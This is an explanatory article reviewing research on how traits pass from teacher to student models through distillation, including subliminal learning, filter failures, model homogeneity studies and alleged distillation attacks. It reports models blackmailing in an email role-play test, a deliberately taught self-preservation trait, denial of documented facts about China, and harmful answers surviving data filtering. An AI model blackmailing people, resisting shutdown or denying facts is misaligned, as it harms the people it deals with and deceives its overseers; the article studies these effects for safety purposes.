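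Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits were in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo had already seen a lot of text in the style of an AI assistant, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone was enough to bring out the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. If so, almost any fine-tuning will bring out an assistant character the model already has, and no small set of examples is responsible. But this can't fully explain date confusion and blackmail in Gemini, where changing the teacher changed the result. For the explanation to work there, different teachers would have to bring out different characters from the same base model.

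The strength of a trait passed to a student depends partly on the teacher's wording, even when the content stays the same. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two deliberately taught traits, concern for animal welfare and self-preservation. Training on text in the teacher's words produced stronger traits than training on the student's own rewriting of the same content. The rewritten text also did less damage to the student's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. A filter that looks only for objectionable content will therefore leave the effect of the teacher's wording in place.

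### The same pattern between unrelated models

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and may have had similar pretraining. A July 2026 replication used openly available models from different companies, with answers to 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo collection.

In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The table shows how often the student blackmailed under different treatments of the 844 prompts that involved role-play.

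| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with a Qwen model answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

Deletion again made no difference, while replacement removed most of the effect. The student still blackmailed more often than the Qwen model that wrote the new answers, which did so 2% of the time.

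Blackmail did not transfer to every student. A Qwen base model with 9 billion parameters blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached about 3%, but it could barely handle the test, which requires a model to read a series of emails and send one of its own. Lack of ability is less likely to explain the Qwen result, since that student engaged with the scenario and dismissed the compromising emails as personal. Unlike the Qwen model, Nemotron had already completed its training as an assistant, but it isn't clear that this caused the difference.

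A second experiment used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher. When asked about subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, it denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which denied about 1% before training. A classifier searched all 20,000 training answers for material on these subjects and found four examples. Trained on the remaining answers, the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Nearly all of the effect must therefore have come from answers that the classifier considered unrelated to China, although more general political answers might have contributed.

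Adding answers on the sensitive subjects had a much larger effect than deleting them. Adding Qwen's answers to 660 more prompts about China raised the student's rate of denial to 48%. Using a more honest Gemma model's answers to the same prompts instead lowered the rate to about 5%. The training data still included 20,000 answers from Qwen, but the 660 from Gemma, about 3% as many, largely cancelled Qwen's influence on this trait.

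Negative emotion also transferred in this replication, from Gemma 3 27B to the Qwen base model. The student's average score after filtering was only 0.68 out of 10, and most of the emotion was very mild, but a control student trained on a Llama model's answers scored lower. A stricter filter that removed nearly twice as many examples lowered the score only to 0.63. DeepMind, by contrast, had found that the teacher made little difference to this trait. The results may differ because Gemma 3 is unusually emotional, or because the Gemini base model already had a stronger tendency toward negative emotion.

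The emotion experiment also tested whether the student behaved like Gemma because it identified as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names changed what the student called itself but left its negative emotion just as high. This is further evidence that a model's self-description and the rest of its behaviour can change separately.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

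A filter could fail simply because it overlooks faint signs of a trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, seemed to rule out this possibility by using training data that contained no words. They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to a whole conversation, saying that it loved owls. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers, kept only answers in a strict numerical format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The student's preference for owls increased substantially.

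The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning. One teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and its students gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

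Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. Neither they nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find the trait in the data. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, however, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

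### Why the starting model matters

A student can acquire a teacher's preference by training on the teacher's numbers, as in this example of a model with only two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises v to 1, which also changes its answer from 0 to 1. A student starts from the original weights and is trained only to answer 1. Since the answer depends equally on both weights, training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5, which gives the student half of its teacher's preference for owls.

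Suppose instead the student comes from another family, in which the answer to the number question is u − v. Training it to answer 1 moves its weights to u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, which lowers its preference for owls. The same number has the opposite effect because the two families compute their answers from their weights differently.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for models that share their starting weights. In simplified form, let a be the list of changes that gave the teacher its trait, and J_x a table of how strongly each weight affects the model's output on training input x. If a is small, the teacher's output on x differs from the original model's by J_x a. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs then changes the student's weights by

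b = η Σ_x J_xᵀ J_x a

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each weight's change in the teacher by its change in the student and adding up the results gives

a · b = η Σ_x |J_x a|²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. This holds only if both models have the same J_x, and therefore the same starting weights. It also covers only one small step, and the sum can be zero if the weights that produce the trait don't affect the training outputs. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the theorem makes subliminal learning plausible but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

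Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect inside language models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues found that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that fine-tuning a student on lists of numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. Reversing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

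This account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in a Qwen model (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire the preference either. Among the other 12, preferences that steering easily produced were generally more likely to transfer.

The vectors are of little use between model families. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers a biased Qwen teacher had written. If both models represented the trait in the same way, a vector that helped OLMo predict its own biased text should also have helped it predict Qwen's. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one, even when the training examples were selected to suit the student.

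Subliminal learning may also depend on low-rank fine-tuning, the training method used in most experiments on open models. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Blank and colleagues did not find subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, and Nief and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is an artefact of low-rank training. Developers who retrain whole models may therefore see little of it.

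### What could carry a trait between families

Subliminal learning can't readily explain why a Llama student acquired Qwen's denials or why Nemotron began to blackmail, because those students didn't share their teachers' starting weights. The training data also left far more room for meaningful clues, since the OLMo prompts ask for ordinary answers in words rather than lists of numbers.

The simplest alternative explanation is that filters miss mild examples. An answer that is slightly evasive about politics may score zero for censorship of China and still make a student model slightly more evasive, and the effect of thousands of such answers could add up. This fits the finding that a stricter filter for negative emotion removed mostly borderline cases and changed little. The explanation is also hard to refute, because a more sensitive filter might always have found examples that the others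 missed.

Another possibility is that the student infers a character from the teacher's answers as a whole. A base model has been trained on text by many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning may increase the probability of whichever kind would have produced the training data. If writers who hedge in a certain way also tend to avoid criticising governments, the student may learn both habits from examples that contain only the first. DeepMind considers its results mild evidence for this explanation, because traits changed gradually as the mixture of answers changed. The students probably did not infer a single overall "Gemini" character, since date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion responded differently to the same changes. It is also harder to explain why the Nemotron and Qwen students both learned from Gemma's answers but only one began to blackmail. The two may have had different characters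 available to infer.

Some researchers report phantom transfer, an effect closely related to subliminal learning that does cross model families. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), earlier work showed that a teacher with a trait in its system prompt can pass it to students from other families, even when the text is filtered by meaning. But the filters may not have fully removed the meaning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which describes cross-family transfer of a liking for particular leaders, places and religions, acknowledges that the effect is not strictly subliminal because the training text keeps associations with its target. In one case, a student trained on data from a pro-Stalin teacher came to love Lenin. A student might learn this from loosely Soviet associations, but it would be a strange result if the text carried a hidden code for Stalin. Filters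 can also miss indirect references, such as rain or fish and chips when the subject is London.

A comment on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* proposes calling such cases "subtle generalization" and predicts they will be less alarming. The commenter guesses that mixing in ordinary helpful and harmless data would make blatantly bad behaviour hard to produce. The 660 honest answers about China support that guess. DeepMind's result is less reassuring, because Gemini answers raised the blackmail rate even though they made up under 1% of an otherwise ordinary mixture.

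The form of the data may matter as much as the relationship between the models. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different architectures. They suggest that number lists fail to do this because different models represent numbers differently. Models that have all learned English may have enough in common for an association in one to work in another. Nobody has yet identified the words or patterns that carry blackmail or censorship through a filter, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

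### Ten generations of students

A student can become a teacher, either because a developer intends it or because its text ends up on the web. Vo and colleagues tested whether a subliminal trait survives repeated transfer. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had them continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained no words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. That student wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations, in three separate chains.

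The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about choosing an animal, and the untreated model never did. The average rate across the three chains fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. If owls were equally likely to come up on every question, two first-generation students would both mention them about 31% of the time, and two tenth-generation students about 4%. The true figure for the tenth generation is probably higher, because each of those students mentioned owls on only 6 to 9 of the 20 questions, and some questions may prompt both students to mention them.

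The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. They measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the untreated model's, in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' had. At one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed 57.5% of the teachers' shift. The shift shrank slowly across generations and had almost levelled off, while the behaviour continued to decline.

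When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 60 answers per chain, but their activations remained shifted in the same direction on every question. The original teachers still named owls at least 75% of the time without the prompt. To test whether the students' shift could still affect behaviour, the researchers calculated the difference between a student's activations and the untreated model's, then added it to the untreated model. With the strongest version of this change, the untreated model mentioned owls 18.9% of the time without the system prompt. The students therefore still had the trait in some form, but testing only their answers without the system prompt would have missed it.

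The ten-generation result shows that a trait can last this long, but gives little evidence of how often one will. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced unusually large amounts of usable data. Eight teachers whose training differed only by random variation all preferred owls completely, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain whose teacher wrote mostly text, very little data reached the first student and the trait died out. All the models shared one base model and used low-rank training, the conditions that most favour subliminal learning.

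Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained recursively on generated text can undergo model collapse, in which their whole range of outputs deteriorates. Rare answers are especially vulnerable. A random sample of 100 answers will miss an answer with a 1% probability about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample won't encounter that answer in training. Later work found that adding real data can prevent collapse. Vo and colleagues instead started each generation from a fresh copy of the base model, so the students kept its general abilities and only the trait was at risk. In a similar experiment with ordinary text, Roe and colleagues (2026) found that seven traits generally held steady or declined over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse.

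### Shared habits and partial transfer

Experiments on inherited traits usually compare a student with its teacher, but some compare students of different teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) trained students from three teachers on the same base models and identified ten characteristic sentence patterns for each teacher. On new prompts, students reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than those of the other teachers, in both mathematics and conversation. Distinctive patterns remained after the researchers removed the markers that some teachers place around their reasoning, so copied formatting alone doesn't explain the result. Two students of the same teacher therefore share habits of phrasing that their base models don't explain.

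A student can pick up its teacher's way of working without the ability that made it successful. In an experiment in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students that learned from different teachers' answers to the same prompts reasoned at about the same length as their own teachers. But Kimi K3, which scored highest of the teachers on the main test at 27.0, produced the student with the lowest score, 19.7. The best student, which scored 22.8, learned from a teacher of middling ability.

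When a trait transfers only partially, two students can share more failures yet agree less overall. Suppose each denied 1% of the facts about China before distillation and denies 35% afterwards, as the Llama student of Qwen does. If their denials fall on unrelated facts, the share of facts that both deny rises from 0.01% to about 12%, but the share on which they agree, by both denying or both not denying, drops from 98% to about 55%. If they deny exactly the same facts, they agree on everything and fail together 35% of the time. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether students inherit the teacher's specific denials or only a general readiness to deny, and finding out requires comparing their answers fact by fact.

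## Other reasons language models resemble one another

Experiments on inherited traits start with a known teacher and look for its influence on the student. In most studies of the models people use, researchers instead found that the models were alike and then had to guess why. A shared teacher is one possible cause, but models could also be alike because they learned from the same human writing, because developers rewarded the same kinds of answers, or because a question had only one good answer.

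### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The paper concentrates on 25 of these models. When the 25 wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 answers formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map of the answers' embeddings. Answers in the larger cluster described time as a river, and those in the smaller one described it as a weaver.

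Across all the requests, the average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81. This figure measures how close their answers were on average, not the percentage that matched. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale. The two models also sometimes used identical wording, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

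The 0.81 similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o may have causes other than distillation, even though DeepSeek-V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. The GPT models, like Alibaba's commercial Qwen models, tended to be highly similar even to models from other companies, so a high score with GPT-4o isn't unique to DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear because developers don't publish their training details, but they suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic data as possible explanations.

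### How similar are two different ideas?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to comparing these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary, so they will easily score above that baseline. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated answers a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

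The critics' stricter baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models and identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read the text. The median similarity for these pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude. The least similar models in the original study, at 0.71, were therefore about as close as two answers with different ideas typically are. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were only about 0.1 higher.

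Some excess similarity remained under the stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of same-request pairs in the original study. However, Jiang and colleagues got the 61.2% by comparing each model's answers with other answers by the same model. It is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but not much evidence about similarity between different models.

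Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude label what each time metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from the original 43 models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% included weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were more concentrated on one idea than that description suggests. Two of these answers drawn at random will both include a river about four times in five. Schaeffer and colleagues also found rivers in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

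People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers they received. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does include human answers, to 30 prompts in each language, and they vary much more than the models' answers. The size of this gap depended far more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language such as its word structure.

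### Similar meaning in different words

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests using 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. They used two baselines, pairs of answers from the same model and random pairs drawn from all requests and models, and combined them in one score:

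N = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do.

For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within one model, which gives a score of 0.905. The score was 0.341 for overlap in word sequences, 0.115 for how answers opened and 0.101 for how they closed. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The embedding score exaggerates the similarity, though, because the random pairs mostly answer different requests. Compared directly, the distance between models is 74% larger than the distance within one model.

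Embeddings also miss much of what people notice. The researchers had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

The low scores for wording are weak evidence against distillation as the main cause. Student models tend to pick up their teacher's characteristic phrases, so if most of these models had learned from the same teacher, their wording should be alike too. But a developer can train a new style into a model after distillation without changing its ideas.

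Whether models become more alike over time also depends on the measure. In five families of open models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the distance measured by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Individual models became more repetitive on most measures. A growing reliance on shared teachers would more likely make models converge on both measures of meaning.

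### One word from 105 models

One-word answers avoid most of these difficulties, because two answers either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or cheeses, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered each prompt eight times. The first version covered 44 models, with data from July 2026, and Parikh collected data on the rest by early October.

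In 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. Oak made up 95% of all the answers for a tree, and hammer made up 95% for a tool. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer usually agreed on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

People's answers vary more than language models' do. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with a published survey of American students from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. When each model got only one vote, so that its own repetition couldn't inflate the result, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The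 procedures differed somewhat, because the students were asked for several examples and the models for only one, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. It shows that the models don't simply reproduce how often people give each answer.

Word frequency doesn't explain the models' agreement either. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but when the models were asked for a vegetable, only 4 of 828 answers were "potato". A program that picked among the models' answers in proportion to how often each appears in ordinary text would give the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time.

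### Whether the Census follows lineage

Parikh tested whether related models share rare answers. Among the 5,460 pairs of models, none shared significantly more rare answers than expected from the two models' general tendencies. This pairwise test is weak because 96 prompts give two models few chances to share a rare answer. When Parikh pooled the pairs by model family, relatives shared more rare answers than expected. Of the 93 models with relatives in the Census, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with an expected 43.

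Rare answers therefore depend to some extent on a model's family, meaning a line of models such as Claude or Qwen, but models from different companies all give common answers such as "oak". Members of a family usually share much of their pretraining text and training methods, so the result can't show that distillation within the family made their answers similar.

The results for models with a documented teacher are mixed, so learning from another model evidently doesn't by itself make a model's choices typical. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned from text written by GPT models, yet it gave the least typical answers in the Census, including 32% that no other model gave. Much of this came from random sampling, but Phi-4 still ranked first for unusual answers when Parikh requested the least random setting. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model and both have synthetic reasoning in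 their training history. V3-0324 repeated one answer all eight times on 35 prompts, while V3.2 did so on 7, and their most common answers differed on 40 of the 96 prompts.

### Likeness that begins in pretraining

Base models already share some preferences. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave three base models the opening of a reply, "Sure! Happy to help", followed by the start of a metaphor to complete. The table shows the most common comparison in 100 completions for each topic.

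| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

When the subject is time, OLMo and Qwen would give the same comparison in at least 65% of cases, since 0.85 × 0.76 is about 0.65. Llama and OLMo would match in at most 24%, even though each is just as repetitive. Pretraining can therefore make two models answer a question very similarly or very differently before either is trained as an assistant.

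Parikh found the same kind of preference in the probabilities that base models gave to the Census's leading answers. The base models ranked the field's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

Fortier and colleagues then tested what fine-tuning adds. They trained the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other topics, which taught it the format without supplying an answer for any of the five topics. The model still showed a clear favourite comparison for four of the five. In further runs, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, but when it used the sixth most common comparison, that one made up only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

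The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and strengthen a preference but can't introduce one. Their results don't support the second claim, because the model learned the sandwich once the example appeared five to seven times, which was under 1% of the training data. A teacher that supplies thousands of answers could easily repeat an unusual choice that often. The finding about single examples suggests that distillation will make two students agree most readily where both base models already leaned towards the teacher's answer, and this agreement would be partly due to pretraining.

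Overlapping pretraining data is the obvious explanation for base models' shared preferences, but the evidence is indirect. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the data, and in a preliminary check, how often a comparison occurs in pretraining text did not by itself predict the model's favourite. They also had Claude write the 30 training metaphors, so that experiment did not fully exclude a teacher's influence. The base-model test avoids this problem, unless the models had already been trained on AI-written metaphors from the web.

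### Rewards for typical answers

After SFT, developers usually train a model on preferences, by showing it pairs of answers and making the preferred one more likely, or by having a reward model score its answers. This can make models alike even if they have no teacher in common. In a standard form of reward training, which includes a penalty β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

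new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Equal rewards leave the odds between good answers unchanged, but a small bonus for the typical answer has a large effect when β is small. Suppose two models give three answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). They give the same answer 29% of the time. If both developers' raters slightly prefer the second answer, giving it an extra reward of 2β, training multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 7.4. The two models then give the same answer 60% of the time.

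Jiang and colleagues found that reward models match human ratings less well on answers where people's tastes differ, which is consistent with rewards that reflect a single standard of quality. According to Parikh, GX-Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that common versions of reward training optimize for a distribution with a single peak.

Tests on open models have given conflicting results about how much this stage contributes. Parikh ran the Census on versions saved after each stage of training. The table shows how often each version gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

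| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT changed similarity the most each time, and Tülu became slightly less similar to the other models afterwards. The similarity figures for base models are too low because these models often fail to answer the question. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that models were already repeating themselves heavily after SFT, though they measured each model's similarity to itself rather than to other models.

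Qiu and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training than Parikh did. The average embedding distance between models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after preference training, and the models' wording and sentence content also became more similar. Both results can be right, because Qiu and colleagues compared these models with one another on long answers, whereas Parikh compared each with the 105 models on single words. Preference training may make the content of long answers more similar while hardly changing which tree a model names when asked for one. If other models wrote the preferred answers, some of this effect is distillation.

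How a company runs its model also affects how much it resembles others. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning users can turn off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. On average, those answers were about one and a half times as common among the other models as the answers given with reasoning off. This similarity arises while the model is in use, so studying only the training data would miss it.

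### Questions with one right answer

As models become more accurate on factual questions, they agree more often because they give the same correct answers. Their agreement on a benchmark would therefore rise even if every developer worked in isolation.

Open-ended requests are less constrained, but they still have this problem. Nearly a quarter of the requests in Jiang and colleagues' full collection involve explaining a concept, and two accurate explanations of photosynthesis will have a lot in common. The Census largely avoids this problem, though models may occasionally leave out an answer because it is arguably wrong. For example, 11% of the students named tomato as a vegetable, but the models almost never did, perhaps because a tomato is botanically a fruit. That can't explain why the models also rarely name orange, the first fruit named by 14% of the students but in only 3 of 828 model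 answers.

### AI-written text in the training data

Chatbots wrote some of the web pages used for pretraining, so models from different companies have unintentionally been trained on the same chatbots' output. This could make even base models alike, and the three base models in Fortier and colleagues' test all came out after ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to produce repetitive metaphors because its pretraining data included more assistant-style text.

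If AI-written text on the web were steadily making models alike, newer models should give more typical answers. In the Census, the answers of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more typical over successive releases, but those of several recent Claude models became less typical. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, there was no clear trend across the six main families. These results neither confirm the explanation nor rule it out, because many things besides the web's contents change between releases.

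Parikh found a more specific clue in the word "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these contain an imaginary tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. A model wrote the tool's outputs, so OLMo may have learned to favour the word from that model. But the share fell to 2% by the end of training, and two smaller models never chose the word at any stage. Parikh calls the link a correlation and proposes retraining a base model with and without those examples.

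### A test of models' internal geometry

If distillation makes models alike, it might also leave a trace in how they represent information. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested this in 14 small models after writing down a prediction. He used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, he subtracted the model's activations for one sentence from those for the other at the final full stop, a token both sentences share. He took the direction in which these differences were largest as the model's axis for truth.

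Vicidomini found a separate axis for each category of facts and compared how the axes were arranged in different models. The arrangements agreed to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher showed the arrangement more strongly than both families of distilled models, which should have shown it most strongly if shared teachers were responsible.

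This is evidence that models can develop a similar internal organisation without a common teacher, but it reveals much less about their answers. A model that always names oak and another that always names maple could separate true statements about trees from false ones in the same way. Distillation could also change which of several valid answers a model prefers without affecting how it represents facts. And if nearly all models arrange these facts similarly, a teacher can add little to the similarity, so the test could miss an influence that would be obvious in the models' answers. The study is also small. It was done by one independent researcher and included only two distilled families.

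### How much could be due to distillation

None of these studies changed the teacher while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show what share of the similarity distillation causes, though they give some idea of the range. In the Hivemind study, the similarity score for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.10 higher than the score for the least similar pair of models. A direct link between the two could account for all of that difference or none of it. An influence common to all the models, such as AI-written web text, wouldn't show up in the difference.

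The range is wider for one-word answers. SFT produced 31 of the 34 points by which OLMo 3.1 32B moved towards the field's favourites. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote at least some of the answers in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, so this stage was partly distillation. Distillation could therefore account for as much as nine-tenths of the movement, or close to none of it if training on human answers would have moved the model just as far. SFT did not increase the number of categories in which the model ranked the field's favourite first, which suggests that it mainly strengthened choices the base model already preferred.

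Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two different base models on answers from people, from two different teachers or from a shared teacher, and comparing match probabilities on Census-style questions. Suppose the base models match 20% of the time, measured from the probabilities they give each answer because they follow instructions poorly, and that the rate is 35% after training on human answers, 45% with two different teachers and 50% with a shared one. Fine-tuning itself would account for 15 points of the rise, learning from AI instead of people for 10, and sharing a teacher for the remaining 5, which are the only points that count as homogenisation.

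Giving every copy the same preference training afterwards would show whether that stage widens or closes the gap. Removing the influence of chatbot-written text on the web is harder, and would require base models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia. Such models are weak by current standards, but naming a tree requires little capability.

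## Shared teachers, bias and failures in common

If distillation makes students alike, its effect on the public depends on how many widely used models share teachers. There is no full count of these models. Some developers name their teachers in technical reports, but for others the evidence comes mainly from companies and governments that accuse them of copying.

### Teachers that developers name

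The clearest cases of shared teachers are among open models. DeepSeek used R1 to train Qwen and Llama models, and R1 and QwQ-32B generated some of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia also trained its models of that name on R1's reasoning, so at least three organisations have released students of R1. Microsoft used GPT models as teachers for Phi-4, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a later version on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini.

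Developers tend to choose the same teachers partly because they can read each other's comparisons. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried several teachers and found that QwQ-32B produced students that reasoned better than R1's did, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B. They released 1.2 million training examples with QwQ's answers. Two developers who use that dataset share both a teacher and its specific answers, including any mistakes.

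Some model owners encourage developers to use their models as teachers. In October 2024, according to Techzine, OpenAI gave developers instructions for distilling its leading models through its own API. Companies that distilled models this way did not have to announce it, so the resulting student models are hard to count.

### Teachers that companies are accused of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accusation against Alibaba followed in June. In its letter to two US senators, Anthropic said the 28.8 million exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic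 says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

The June figure is out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese laboratories and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The two Alibaba figures cover some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together.

Whether the accused companies copied the same models matters more for homogenisation than the number of exchanges. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, addressed this question in a joint advisory in September, which The Next Web summarises in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The table combines the agencies' account with Anthropic's figures, some of which come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

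| Company | US models or tools it allegedly targeted | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | 3.4 million, June to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 13 million, reported in February 2026 |

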